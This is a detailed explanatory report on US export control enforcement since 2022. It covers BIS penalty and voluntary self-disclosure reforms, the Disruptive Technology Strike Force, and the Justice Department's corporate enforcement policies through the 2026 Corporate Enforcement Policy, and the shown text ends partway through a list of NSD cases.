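# BIS and Justice Department corporate enforcement policies on US export controls since 2022

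## What did BIS change in 2022, and how does the Strike Force fit in?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses, such as advanced computer chips. The Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) prosecutes people and companies that deliberately violate those controls. From 2022 onward, both rewrote their policies on corporate violations to seek heavier penalties in serious cases and offer leniency to companies that reported their own violations. BIS later began to count it against companies if they found a serious violation and chose not to report it, and to reward companies that reported violations by others.

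### Civil and criminal enforcement

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which sets the maximum penalties. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and how the recipient will use it, according to *In the ‘Strike Zone’* (2025), an article by three lawyers in the New York Law Journal.

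The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send them the items specified in their listing. Licenses for some of them are nearly impossible to get. For example, when BIS listed 260 parties with ties to the Russian defense sector in early 2022, its policy was to refuse every application.

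A violation can lead to a civil case, a criminal case or both. In civil cases, BIS's Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) investigates and Commerce Department lawyers negotiate or litigate. Civil liability is strict, so BIS does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law. In 2022 the maximum civil fine was $328,121 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a party from taking part in exports subject to the EAR. In June 2022 it issued a temporary denial order against three related US companies. According to BIS, they had sent customers' drawings of space and defense prototypes to China for 3D printing, without a license and without telling the customers.

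In criminal cases, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted willfully, meaning with knowledge that the conduct was unlawful (Sandberg-Zakian, Hulnick and Johnson, *Disclosure Strategy After BIS Export Control Policy Update*, 2022). An individual can go to prison for up to twenty years.

Criminal and administrative cases differ less for companies than they might seem to, because a company cannot go to prison. Axelrod (2022) emphasized this point in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Axelrod Delivers Remarks*. BIS can impose large fines, require a company to overhaul its compliance program and, in extreme cases, take away its ability to export. A conviction does more damage to the company's reputation and has some collateral consequences. If this is right, BIS had been choosing to settle for small fines, and a new policy could change them without a new law.

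### The problem that Axelrod described

Matthew Axelrod led export enforcement at BIS from December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, until January 2025. *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* (Axelrod, 2024) compares his staff of about 150 agents and 40 analysts with the more than 32 million dual-use exports in 2021. Investigation alone could not cover that volume, so BIS had to rely on deterrence and on companies policing themselves.

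He thought the existing practice served neither purpose. In the files of serious cases, he found conduct he considered really harmful to national security, but "the end result was like a $50,000 fine" (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Hoping New Enforcement Policies Clear Case 'Backlog,' Official Says*, 2022). He had argued in the spring that a company could look at fines of that size and decide that paying one now and then was cheaper than a compliance program or a lost sale.

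Meanwhile, minor cases were piling up. Agents and lawyers could spend months arguing over whether a fine should be $40,000 or $30,000. In 2021, BIS received about 400 voluntary self-disclosures, in which companies report that they may have broken the rules. Three led to administrative action and none to a criminal case. The rest ended in a warning letter or a letter saying that BIS would take no action.

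Those numbers are consistent with Axelrod's view that most disclosures concerned small matters, but they would look much the same if BIS had been responding to serious violations with only a letter. The $50,000 figure is an official's impression of the files, not an average.

### Public charging letters

Under the first change, a rule that took effect on June 2, 2022, BIS publishes charging letters when it files them, as prosecutors do with most criminal charges. A charging letter formally opens a civil case before an administrative law judge. BIS used to keep these letters confidential until the case was over, often years later.

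Axelrod gave two reasons in the speech printed with BIS's *Bureau of Industry and Security Announces Changes to Administrative Enforcement Program* (2022). A company that faces publicity has more reason to settle quickly, and other companies learn what BIS is pursuing while they still have time to fix their compliance programs or disclose a violation. BIS first used the rule on June 6, when it charged the Russian oligarch Roman Abramovich over the alleged illegal export of two private planes.

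Before this step, BIS can still negotiate confidentially with a company by sending it a pre-charging letter that sets out what BIS thinks it did wrong. So for a company willing to settle, the rule works mostly as a deadline, because the allegations become public before a settlement only if the talks fail.

### The memorandum of June 30, 2022

Four weeks later, Axelrod sent his whole staff a memorandum with four more changes, effective immediately. All four worked within the existing regulations.

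Axelrod left the written penalty guidelines unchanged but told his staff to apply them more strictly. The guidelines let BIS label a particularly serious case "egregious", which allows a much larger fine, and they list aggravating factors that raise a penalty and mitigating factors that lower it. Axelrod wanted the label used in every case that deserved it. He also wanted staff to apply the aggravating factors as uniformly as they already applied the mitigating ones, which implies that the adjustments had mostly favored companies. He justified this on grounds of fairness as much as deterrence. A company that spends money on compliance loses business to a competitor that ignores the rules, unless BIS penalizes the competitor.

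The memorandum also ended "no admit, no deny" settlements, in which a company paid a reduced penalty without admitting the conduct. Companies now had to admit the underlying facts to get the reduction. Axelrod mainly argued that other exporters learn little from a settlement without an agreed account of what went wrong. He added that other enforcement agencies already required admissions for a lower penalty, and that settlements without admissions deter less.

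This change may be the least secure of the four. BIS wrote much of its new approach into the EAR in September 2024, but the summary of that rule by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) does not list admissions among the main revisions. This suggests the requirement still rests on policy, which a successor can relax without amending a regulation. Axelrod counted the requirement among his achievements in December 2024, a month before he left. Only the individual settlement orders can show whether BIS has kept to it in 2025 and 2026.

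Axelrod introduced settlements without fines for cases that were too serious for a warning letter but did not seriously harm national security. The company admits the conduct and commits to better compliance. BIS imposes a denial order but suspends it on conditions such as training. The aim was to clear the backlog by removing the need to negotiate a fine.

The last change split self-disclosures into two tracks. BIS promised to resolve minor or technical ones within 60 days of the final submission. It assigned an agent and a lawyer to each potentially serious one, and in the gravest cases the Justice Department would assign a lawyer as well. Axelrod wanted agents to focus on the cases that mattered and companies with trivial problems to get an answer sooner.

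### What defense lawyers objected to

Companies had been disclosing violations to BIS partly because BIS penalized few of the cases they reported, and prosecutors took an interest in even fewer. Sandberg-Zakian and colleagues, who advise exporters at the law firm Covington & Burling, warned that the new approach could change this. A company with a minor violation would do better than before, but reporting a serious one might lead to a larger fine, an admission of embarrassing facts, earlier publicity and a criminal investigation. Export Compliance Manager's *Changes to OEE enforcement policy and voluntary self disclosure calculus* (2022) also raised the possibility that harsher penalties would lead companies to reconsider whether and when to disclose.

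The Covington lawyers also worried about the "egregious" label, which matters most to a company that has made many small shipments, because the fine can then depend on the number of violations rather than on the modest sums involved. They wrote that the label could turn a small penalty into a threat to the whole business. They were wary of the settlements without fines as well, because compliance commitments cost money and keep a company under BIS scrutiny for longer, and a customer who sees the words "denial order" may not notice that BIS has suspended it. They also suspected that BIS would use these settlements in some cases that it would previously have closed with a warning letter. If so, a measure that Axelrod presented as a way to resolve small cases would make some of them more burdensome.

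The lawyers recommended taking more care about timing rather than staying silent. The tougher penalties applied whether or not a company had come forward, and disclosure still typically halved the fine. BIS lets a company file a short initial notice and follow it with a full report six months later, so many companies had been notifying BIS at the start of an internal investigation. Now they might want to establish the facts first, at the risk that BIS would hear of the problem from someone else and deny them credit. They also needed to think about telling the Justice Department at the same time, because a disclosure made only to BIS earns no credit under NSD's separate policy.

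Axelrod replied later in 2022 that the change to self-disclosure was "not meant to be scary", since most disclosures still ended with little or no penalty. That was true, but it mainly concerned minor cases, where the lawyers had already conceded that companies might benefit. BIS addressed serious cases in April 2023, when Axelrod announced that it would treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which could increase the penalty.

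### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The policies determine what happens to a company once the government has a case against it. Finding and building the cases is a separate job, and for advanced technology the Justice and Commerce Departments set up a joint body to do it. They launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force on February 16, 2023, a date that the Department of Justice's *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Efforts in First Year* (2024) confirms. The memorandum of June 2022 is therefore more than seven months older than the Strike Force. (Axelrod's speech of December 2024 puts the launch in February 2022, which would reverse the order, but the year is a slip.)

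Axelrod and Matthew Olsen, then the head of NSD, led the Strike Force together. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023), it brought together BIS, NSD, the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US Attorneys' Offices (the local federal prosecutors) in 12 metropolitan regions. It aimed to keep technologies such as supercomputing, artificial intelligence, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing equipment away from China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. The agencies pooled intelligence and trade data to find illegal procurement networks. By December 2024 the Strike Force had teams in 17 locations and had publicly charged 25 criminal cases.

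Many of those cases have little to do with corporate enforcement policy. The defendants described in the New York Law Journal include people who tried to carry banned items to Iran in their luggage and a Russian citizen accused of buying drone electronics through a string of companies. Legitimate US manufacturers are often the suppliers whom the defendants deceived. The policies apply when the company itself is the suspect. A Strike Force investigation can then end in a prosecution, where NSD's policy on companies applies, or in a civil settlement under BIS's penalty guidelines, which also cover cases opened by an ordinary OEE field office. Civil enforcement was part of the Strike Force's work from the start, and Axelrod credited it with a penalty of nearly $6 million against a Pennsylvania company that had shipped goods to parties tied to Chinese military programs.

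The Strike Force initially survived the change of administration in January 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded a comparable group, Task Force KleptoCapture, which had enforced sanctions and export controls against Russia, but left the Strike Force in place. It was credited with charges over Iranian drone parts in April 2025, and the New York Law Journal described it as still operating that September. Its status in late 2026 is less certain. The Justice and Commerce Departments still work together on export cases, and on November 17, 2026 they issued a joint statement on their investigation of the Singaporean company Megaspeed (Department of Justice, 2026), but the statement doesn't show that the Strike Force is still running.

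### The corporate enforcement posts

Both departments also created senior posts for cases against companies. In 2023 NSD announced its first chief counsel for corporate enforcement, along with more than 25 new prosecutors for sanctions evasion, export control violations and similar crimes. In September 2024 BIS named Raj Parekh, a Justice Department lawyer on a one-year loan, as its first chief of corporate enforcement. Parekh's job was to coordinate large corporate investigations among BIS, the Commerce Department's lawyers and the Justice Department.

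Neither arrangement lasted long in its original form. On February 5, 2025, Bondi disbanded NSD's Corporate Enforcement Unit and sent its staff back to their previous posts. Her memorandum, the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), does not mention the chief counsel, so the fate of that position is unclear.

It is harder to judge how much this weakened export enforcement. Bondi directed NSD's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, which handles export prosecutions, toward civil work only under the laws on foreign agents. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *DOJ Narrows Export Work, Terminates Corporate Enforcement Unit* (2025) gives the impression that she did so for the section's work in general, but it kept its power to bring criminal export cases. According to Jenner & Block's *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security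 Enforcement* (2025), most of the section's lawyers had spent only part of their time on the disbanded unit's cases, and the effect on staffing was uncertain.

Parekh left BIS for a law firm in early March 2025 and said the move was unrelated to current events. Neither department replied when Export Compliance Daily asked whether they would replace him (*BIS Corporate Enforcement Chief to Leave Agency*, 2025), and no successor is publicly known. Axelrod had already left, and he joined the law firm Gibson Dunn (Export Compliance Daily, *Former Head of BIS Export Enforcement Joins Gibson Dunn*, 2025). Despite the departures, the BIS policies stay in force until BIS amends the EAR again, because the September 2024 rule wrote the two disclosure tracks, the settlements without fines and the penalty for choosing not to disclose into those regulations.

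## How does disclosure change the civil penalty?

If a company disclosed its violation, the maximum base penalty in a settlement with BIS is halved. The base penalty is the starting amount BIS uses to calculate the fine. How much the reduction matters depends on the size of the transaction, whether BIS calls the case egregious, and how likely BIS was to find out anyway.

### The memos of 2023 and 2024

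Before 2023, a company that did not disclose a violation lost the discount for disclosing but risked nothing more. BIS's penalty guidelines even stated that failing to disclose did not amount to concealment. In a memorandum of April 18, 2023, Axelrod announced that BIS would now hold it against a company if its compliance program had uncovered a significant violation and the company had chosen not to report it. He did not amend the guidelines, which, according to *A New Risk Calculus* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Dechert, already let BIS treat a company's compliance program as either aggravating or mitigating, based partly on whether the company had disclosed the problems it found.

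This could tempt companies not to look for violations. In a speech that BIS (2024) published on January 16, 2024, Axelrod warned against "self-blinding", because a poor compliance program can itself increase a penalty. That risk reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because a company that never investigates still avoids the specific charge of having found a violation and hidden it.

The 2023 memo also covered reporting others. If a company's tip leads to enforcement, BIS treats the tip as "exceptional cooperation", a mitigating factor in any later case against that company, even one about unrelated conduct. Axelrod called this "credit in the bank". Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Department of Commerce Policy Further Incentivizes Disclosures* (2023) describes this part of the memo as a reminder rather than a new policy. The credit has no fixed value, and it is most useful to companies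 that expect to face enforcement themselves. Axelrod also mentioned that a competitor may be making sales that a company gave up in order to comply, which gives even companies that never break the rules a reason to report.

The memo of January 16, 2024 mostly reduced paperwork. As the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) explains, companies could combine minor violations into one quarterly submission, describe them briefly and send everything by email. BIS also made it easier to get permission to deal with goods that someone had already exported illegally.

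The change for illegally exported goods matters because, once a company knows that an item left the country illegally, the EAR bar it from moving, storing, selling or servicing that item without permission. A company that sold a machine illegally and does not disclose the sale must therefore stop maintaining the machine or risk a new violation with each repair.

### Two procedures for disclosing

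BIS's *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024), a rule that took effect on September 16, 2024, wrote most of the three memos into the EAR. It made a firm's deliberate nondisclosure a separate aggravating factor and deleted the sentence about concealment. BIS said it might now bring charges over an undisclosed violation that it would otherwise have handled with a warning letter.

For a minor or technical violation, the company sends a short report with the parties, the destination and the number, type and value of the items. Typical examples are immaterial errors in export filings and records lost in a flood. The company does not have to review its last five years of exports. The 60-day target from 2022 still applies. If OEE suspects a more serious violation, its director can demand a full account.

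For a significant violation, the company notifies OEE as soon as possible and then has 180 days to submit the full account. BIS recommends a review going back five years. The account must explain how the violations happened, identify everyone involved and include supporting documents. The company must certify that it is accurate. OEE can extend the deadline, sometimes only if the company agrees to pause the statute of limitations.

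If the company meets the deadline, its disclosure counts from the date of the first notice, even for violations it discovered later in the review. This date can matter because, under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures*, the part of the EAR that covers disclosure, a company gets no credit if a government agency had already learned substantially the same information elsewhere and begun an inquiry. Senior management must also have authorized the disclosure. BIS can still refer the case to prosecutors even if the disclosure is valid.

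The line between the two procedures is badly drafted. The regulation defines a significant violation as one with aggravating factors "as defined in section III(A)" of the penalty guidelines, but that section covers only willful or reckless conduct. If a company made an honest mistake in classifying an advanced chip and shipped it to a foreign military laboratory, the regulation, read literally, would treat the violation as minor, however much harm it did.

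BIS probably did not intend this. The 2023 memo described significant violations in terms of potential harm to national security. BIS's guidance page for exporters, *Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, refers to sections III(A) to III(C), which add awareness of the conduct and harm to the aims of export controls. The regulation also tells companies that are unsure whether a violation is significant to follow the procedure for significant violations. Following it is safe for a company that has decided to disclose, but this instruction does not settle when BIS may penalize a company that has not. The narrower wording was still in the regulation in December 2025.

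### The base penalty

To set the base penalty, BIS asks whether the company disclosed the violation and whether the case is egregious. Inflation had raised the fixed sum in the statutory maximum to $364,992 by 2024, but for large transactions the maximum is still twice the transaction value. For an illegal export worth $10 million, it is therefore $20 million, and the base penalty has these ceilings:

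| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | $5 million (half the transaction value) | $10 million (half the statutory maximum) |
| Not disclosed | $10 million (the transaction value) | $20 million (the statutory maximum) |

OEE can set the starting amount below its ceiling. It then adjusts that amount for aggravating and mitigating factors, but the penalty cannot exceed the statutory maximum. A company that did not disclose an ordinary $10 million violation could therefore pay more than $10 million.

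The egregious label can cancel out the benefit of disclosing, since a company that discloses an egregious violation faces the same $10 million ceiling as one that fails to disclose an ordinary violation. The label matters even more for small shipments. For 100 undisclosed shipments worth $20,000 each, the ceilings add up to $2 million if the violations are not egregious. If they are, the fixed sum applies to each shipment and the total rises to about $36.5 million. The Covington lawyers warned of this danger in 2022. However, BIS says that when it decides whether a case is egregious, it will consider that many violations can result from one inadvertent error.

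Before the 2024 rule, the base penalty in a non-egregious case could not exceed $125,000 if the company had disclosed the violation or $250,000 if it had not. BIS argued that such low caps gave companies too little reason to invest in compliance. The rule raised the limit for large transactions. BIS gave the example of a disclosed $100 million transaction, for which the limit rose from $125,000 to $50 million. For some small transactions the limit fell, because BIS had previously used a schedule that rounded values up. The base penalty for an undisclosed $100,000 transaction was $170,000 and is now at most $100,000.

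Removing the caps strengthened the reasons both for and against disclosing. In the $100 million example, disclosing used to take at most $125,000 off the base penalty and can now take off as much as $50 million. But a company that discloses also risks a base penalty of $50 million, up from $125,000. A company that thinks BIS is unlikely to catch it could disclose cheaply under the old system but may not be able to under the new one.

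The fine is also harder to predict. The old guidelines gave percentage reductions for some mitigating factors, such as up to 25% for a first violation. BIS removed the percentages because companies had wrongly assumed they were guaranteed, when aggravating factors could offset them. BIS also stopped letting companies put part of a suspended penalty toward their compliance programs, reasoning that they should be paying for those anyway. The director of OEE now decides whether a case is egregious without the assistant secretary's agreement.

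A second drafting error affects that decision. The guidelines tell the director to give substantial weight to four factors, including "D ('individual characteristics')". When BIS added failure to disclose to the list, it made that Factor D and moved individual characteristics to Factor E. The test could therefore refer either to a company's size, experience and history or to its failure to disclose. It probably means individual characteristics, since BIS appears to have forgotten to update the letter. (It seems to have made the same mistake in the section on exceptional cooperation, which refers to actions under "Factor F" when remedial measures are now Factor G.) But a company facing a ceiling of $20 million rather than $10 million would have reason to dispute which factor applies.

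A correction published on October 17, 2024 (BIS 2024) changed only an instruction for inserting the new disclosure rules into the EAR. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* lists no amendment to the penalty guidelines among the regulatory changes from January 20 to September 30, 2025.

### When does silence cost more than disclosure?

Suppose the $10 million violation is not egregious and BIS would impose the full base penalty either way. Disclosing costs $5 million, while staying silent costs $10 million if BIS finds out and nothing if it doesn't. Silence therefore costs more on average when the chance that BIS finds out is above 50%. The threshold is the same in an egregious case, where disclosure cuts the base penalty from $20 million to $10 million.

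The new aggravating factor for nondisclosure can lower the threshold, which is the chance of detection above which a company should expect to pay more by staying silent. If BIS raised the undisclosed penalty by half, to $15 million, the threshold would be one in three. At the statutory maximum of $20 million, it would be one in four. But if the penalty in an egregious case already starts at the maximum, BIS cannot raise it and the threshold stays at 50%. The new factor may therefore have the least effect in some of the cases that BIS most wants companies to disclose.

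On these numbers, a company that puts its chance of being caught at 10% would save money by not disclosing. But the calculation is crude, and it leaves out some factors that favor disclosure, such as the fact that BIS does not fine every company that comes forward. If the company expects only a one-in-five chance of a $5 million fine after disclosing, the average cost of disclosure drops to $1 million and the break-even chance of being caught drops to 10%. A company might hope for those odds because BIS has closed most disclosures with a letter, but most of those cases were minor.

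The chance of detection also depends on people outside the company and can change after the company decides whether to disclose. Levin, Houle and Onwuchekwa-Banogu (2024), in *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies*, advise companies to consider that a competitor, a bank or a whistleblower may report them first. The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) can pay individuals for information about sanctions violations and related export control violations. It also worked with BIS on standard terms that banks use to flag suspected export control evasion in suspicious activity reports. By January 2024, BIS had reviewed more than 500 of these reports and acted on nearly 20%, for example by passing leads to agents or building Entity List cases.

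A company may have other reasons not to disclose. A five-year review is expensive and may uncover more violations. Disclosure may also bring in prosecutors or lead to a denial order, although both could happen after detection too, probably on worse terms. The probability of detection, *p*, is also hard to measure because nobody can count the violations that BIS never discovers.

### Is disclosure still voluntary?

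One objection to the 2023 policy is that disclosure is no longer voluntary if a company faces a larger penalty for staying silent. Disclosure is still formally voluntary, because under the regulation a failure to disclose is not a separate violation unless another provision requires disclosure. BIS defends the policy by arguing that silence can make the harm worse, because the government could have limited the damage in ways the company could not. BIS also considers a decision not to disclose to be evidence of a weak commitment to compliance.

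The argument about harm is convincing when the goods are still in transit or the buyer still needs parts and service. It is weaker for an old shipment because the government can do little about it. Close legal questions are harder still. The rule penalizes a company that uncovers a "significant apparent violation" and chooses not to report it, but does not make clear whether this includes a company whose lawyers conclude in good faith that there was no violation, if BIS later disagrees.

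### Did more companies come forward?

BIS says the policies worked. Its press release on the 2024 rule, *Commerce Implements Regulatory Changes to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024), compares the twelve months after the policies were announced with the twelve months before. Significant disclosures rose by nearly 30%, and industry tips that produced actionable leads rose by nearly 20%. The release gives no counts and does not specify which of the three memos marks the start of the twelve months.

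In his January 2024 speech, Axelrod had reported larger increases. Potentially serious disclosures rose by nearly 80% from fiscal year 2022 to fiscal year 2023, while total disclosures stayed at nearly 500 a year. Tips from industry rose by 33% between April and December 2023, compared with the same months of 2022. These figures cover different periods and categories from the later ones, so the two sets do not necessarily conflict. But the penalty for not disclosing cannot explain the whole 80% rise, because Axelrod announced it more than halfway through fiscal year 2023.

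Other explanations are possible. The United States imposed broad new controls on Russia in early 2022 and on advanced chips for China that October, so companies had more ways to commit serious violations. BIS staff also decide which disclosures to mark as serious, and they may have marked more of them once the 2022 memorandum required them to sort disclosures into two tracks. The effect of the memos cannot be separated from these other factors without a comparison group, such as disclosures under a program whose policy did not change.

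The steady total suggests that the tougher approach of 2022 did not deter large numbers of companies from disclosing, as some defense lawyers had feared it would. But all of these figures predate the removal of the caps in September 2024, which could make disclosing a large non-egregious violation much more expensive.

### Are the maximum fines too low?

David Peters, who now holds Axelrod's former position, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that ECRA's maximum penalty is not enough to punish violators and make companies take compliance seriously (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). The fixed sum in that maximum had risen to about $374,000, and he cited a maximum of about $1.2 million under the law on arms exports for comparison. He invited Congress to consider a higher limit but did not propose a figure or endorse a particular bill.

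The comparison matters mainly for small transactions. If a transaction is worth more than about $187,000, twice its value exceeds ECRA's fixed sum. Raising that sum to $1.2 million would increase the maximum only for transactions worth less than about $600,000. That could affect companies that export cheap components or technical data with a low invoice price. To increase the maximum for a large sale of chips or chipmaking equipment, Congress would have to raise the multiple instead.

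The current maximum constrains BIS in some big cases, since it had just fined the equipment maker Applied Materials the maximum, $252 million. But in non-egregious cases, BIS's guidelines set the base penalty at no more than a quarter or half of what the law usually allows for large transactions. BIS could change those limits without Congress.

Peters also described BIS's enforcement resources as "spread thin", with $87 million in funding in fiscal year 2025. The administration had asked for a 123% increase for 2026, and Congress had recently provided some more money. Peters pointed out that enforcement brought in far more than it cost in 2025, including $192 million in criminal and civil penalties. But 2025 is a weak guide to a normal year, because one large settlement raised the total. According to BIS, civil penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, and $95 million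 of the 2025 figure came from a settlement with the chip design software company Cadence.

If Congress doubled the statutory maximum, both ceilings for egregious cases would double, so the basic threshold would stay at 50%. In a non-egregious case, BIS would have more room to penalize companies that don't disclose, and the lowest possible threshold for the $10 million transaction would fall from one in four to one in eight. More agents and analysts would instead raise the chance of detection. Higher fines could deter companies from breaking the rules, but for a company that has already broken them and is deciding whether to disclose, more investigators would probably matter more.

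## When will the Justice Department decline to prosecute a company that reports itself?

Since March 2026, the Justice Department's policy has been to decline to prosecute a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the underlying problem, unless there are aggravating circumstances. Before then, the department's National Security Division (NSD) usually promised such a company only a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), a contract in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges if the company meets certain conditions. Either way, the company must give up what it gained from the violation.

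These policies matter when a violation may have been willful. The Department of Justice's *NSD Enforcement Policy for Business Organizations* (2023) notes that a defendant can act willfully without knowing which law the conduct breaks. An export manager who hides a buyer's identity because he knows the sale is forbidden therefore acts willfully, even if he has never heard of the EAR.

### What NSD offered in 2023

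The conditions in the March 1, 2023 version were disclosure, cooperation and remediation. The company had to tell NSD about the violation reasonably soon after discovering it, and prove that it had been prompt. The disclosure did not count if the company was already obliged to report the conduct, or if exposure or a government investigation was imminent. It had to include all the relevant non-privileged facts that the company knew and identify the people involved. The company did not need to finish its internal investigation first.

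A company could still get credit from the Justice Department if it did not know the government was already investigating. BIS is stricter, since an inquiry already under way can rule out credit.

To cooperate fully, a company had to volunteer evidence, give updates on any internal investigation and make employees, including those abroad, available for interviews. If it said that foreign privacy law prevented it from handing over documents, it had to prove this and suggest another way for NSD to get the evidence. To remediate, it had to find the root cause of the violation, run an effective compliance program and discipline those responsible, including by recouping pay.

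If a company met all three conditions, NSD generally did not seek a guilty plea and presumed that the company would get an NPA and pay no fine. NSD could also decline to prosecute, but it did not promise to.

The presumption no longer applied if there were substantial aggravating factors. Some concerned the company, such as pervasive misconduct, involvement of upper management, repeated violations, profits from the violations that were large relative to its overall profits, or fraud or corruption to conceal the exports. Others concerned the goods and the buyer, such as dealings with designated terrorists, nuclear or missile items sent to a country of proliferation concern, and military items sent to a hostile foreign power. The list did not mention advanced civilian chips, but it only gave examples, and elsewhere the policy referred more broadly to "particularly sensitive" items.

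Even with aggravating factors, NSD could choose an NPA. It could also seek a guilty plea or a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but put them on hold. In that case, disclosure at least halved the maximum fine. The law normally allows a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime, so for a gain of $10 million the limit fell from $20 million to $10 million. The company also had to forfeit its proceeds.

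### Why NSD was stricter than other prosecutors

The Justice Department's Criminal Division, which handles crimes such as fraud and foreign bribery, was already more lenient. By January 2023, it presumed it would decline to prosecute companies that met similar conditions, according to Covington's *DOJ’s Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023). The National Security Division (NSD) justified its tougher approach by citing the harm that export control and sanctions violations can do to national security. It said prosecutors had to balance encouraging disclosure against deterring very serious offenses.

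The potential for harm is also a reason for leniency, because the more dangerous a shipment is, the more the government gains from hearing about it early. But some companies may take more risks if they expect to escape prosecution by confessing. How lenient NSD should be depends on which effect is larger, and its policy cites no evidence on that.

The National Security Division (NSD) issued its first guidance on voluntary self-disclosure in October 2016 and made it more lenient with each revision. *DOJ Releases Guidance for Business Organizations Regarding Voluntary Self-Disclosures* (Shane and Scheetz, 2016) suggested that the first version complicated a once streamlined process of reporting to the relevant agency. According to *DOJ's Superseding Policy Muddies Trade Crime Disclosures* (Fagell, Sandberg-Zakian and Van, 2026), that version was notable mainly for offering less leniency than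 other parts of the department. Under the December 2019 version, the presumed outcome was a non-prosecution agreement.

The March 7, 2024 version kept most of the 2023 text but added a policy on mergers and acquisitions, which Mayer Brown's *US DOJ’s National Security Division Updates Enforcement Policy* (2024) describes as an expansion of a footnote. If a company bought another business, found violations there and promptly disclosed them, NSD presumed that it would not prosecute the buyer. The presumption did not cover the acquired business.

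### Why a report to BIS is not enough

Reporting to BIS can lower the civil penalty, but NSD's 2023 policy gave no credit for disclosures made only to BIS or to the agencies that enforce sanctions and arms export rules.

The department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP), which replaced NSD's policy in March 2026, is slightly more flexible. Disclosures made only to regulators "generally do not qualify", but prosecutors may count them as cooperation or remediation, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The CEP accepts some disclosures that go to a regulator first, according to a National Law Review summary, but relying on that exception would be risky for a company.

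Deciding whether to notify the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) as well as BIS is hardest when a company does not yet know whether anyone acted willfully. Suppose it discovers that a sales office shipped servers to a buyer on the Entity List, assumes this was a mistake and reports it only to BIS. Months later, its lawyers find messages showing that the staff knew the sale was illegal. By then BIS may have referred the case to prosecutors, and it could be too late to get credit from NSD for self-reporting. The company could avoid this by notifying both agencies at the start, but that would invite prosecutors to examine what might be an innocent error.

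Under both policies, a company that reports in good faith to a Justice Department office other than the National Security Division (NSD) can still receive credit for reporting itself if NSD later handles the case. In guidance issued on March 30, 2026, NSD still urged companies to report potential national security crimes directly to it.

### What changed in 2026

The Department of Justice released its Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP) on March 10, 2026 to make its treatment of companies more uniform. The CEP covers all corporate crimes except certain antitrust offenses, and the National Security Division confirmed in guidance on March 30 that it applies to export controls. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies To Export Control And Sanctions* (2026) calls the new presumed outcome "materially more favorable" for companies.

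The table assumes that the company cooperated fully and fixed the problem.

| | NSD policy of 2023 | CEP of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid disclosure, no aggravating circumstances | Presumed NPA without a fine | Declination |
| Valid disclosure, aggravating circumstances | NPA possible but not presumed; otherwise, at least 50% off the maximum fine | Declination possible; otherwise an NPA, unless the circumstances are multiple or particularly egregious |
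| Good-faith report that does not qualify as a voluntary disclosure | No specific outcome promised | NPA, unless there are multiple or particularly egregious aggravating circumstances |

Under the CEP, these NPAs are supposed to last less than three years and not require an independent compliance monitor. The company gets 50% to 75% off the low end of the fine range in the US Sentencing Guidelines. That formula is awkward for export cases because the Guidelines' rules for calculating corporate fines do not apply to export control and sanctions charges, as NSD pointed out in 2023.

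How much more lenient the CEP is depends on what NSD considers an aggravating circumstance. The CEP lists the "nature and seriousness of the offense" as one, but Fagell and colleagues, lawyers at Covington & Burling, point out that it does not explain how prosecutors should judge this. NSD's old list of examples is no longer in force. If NSD regards almost every willful export violation as serious, few companies will be entitled to a declination. Some could be worse off, because they would get an NPA with a fine, whereas the 2023 policy presumed an NPA without a fine.

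The CEP may be more lenient toward companies that have settled with BIS before. NSD's old list included past administrative violations, whereas the CEP refers to "a criminal adjudication or resolution" that either occurred within the last five years or involved similar misconduct.

Companies that prosecutors are already investigating in secret may find it harder to qualify under the CEP. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy*, the 2025 model for the CEP, gives credit only if the department did not already know about the misconduct. The CEP appears to keep this condition, since it retains an exception for whistleblowers. If an employee reports a violation both internally and to the department, the company can still qualify by disclosing it as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days of the internal report.

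The 2023 policy let NSD decide whether to decline prosecution. Under the CEP, the head of the relevant division "and/or" the local US Attorney must approve the outcome, in coordination with the Deputy Attorney General's office. Fagell and colleagues say this wording makes it unclear how much authority a US Attorney has in a national security case.

Morgan Lewis' *Unified Enforcement Meets National Security* (2026) interprets the March 30 guidance as a sign that NSD will bring more cases. That may be right, but guidance on how to report violations is weak evidence for it.

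### Four cases under NSD's own policies

In roughly a decade, NSD publicly resolved only four cases under its own policies, according to Fagell and colleagues. In each, the company had disclosed the violations itself:

- **SAP (2021).** The software company admitted making several million dollars in profit by providing US-controlled software and services to Iran. It received an NPA.
- **MilliporeSigma (2024).** Employees of this biochemical company defrauded it and caused it to violate export controls. NSD declined to prosecute the company.
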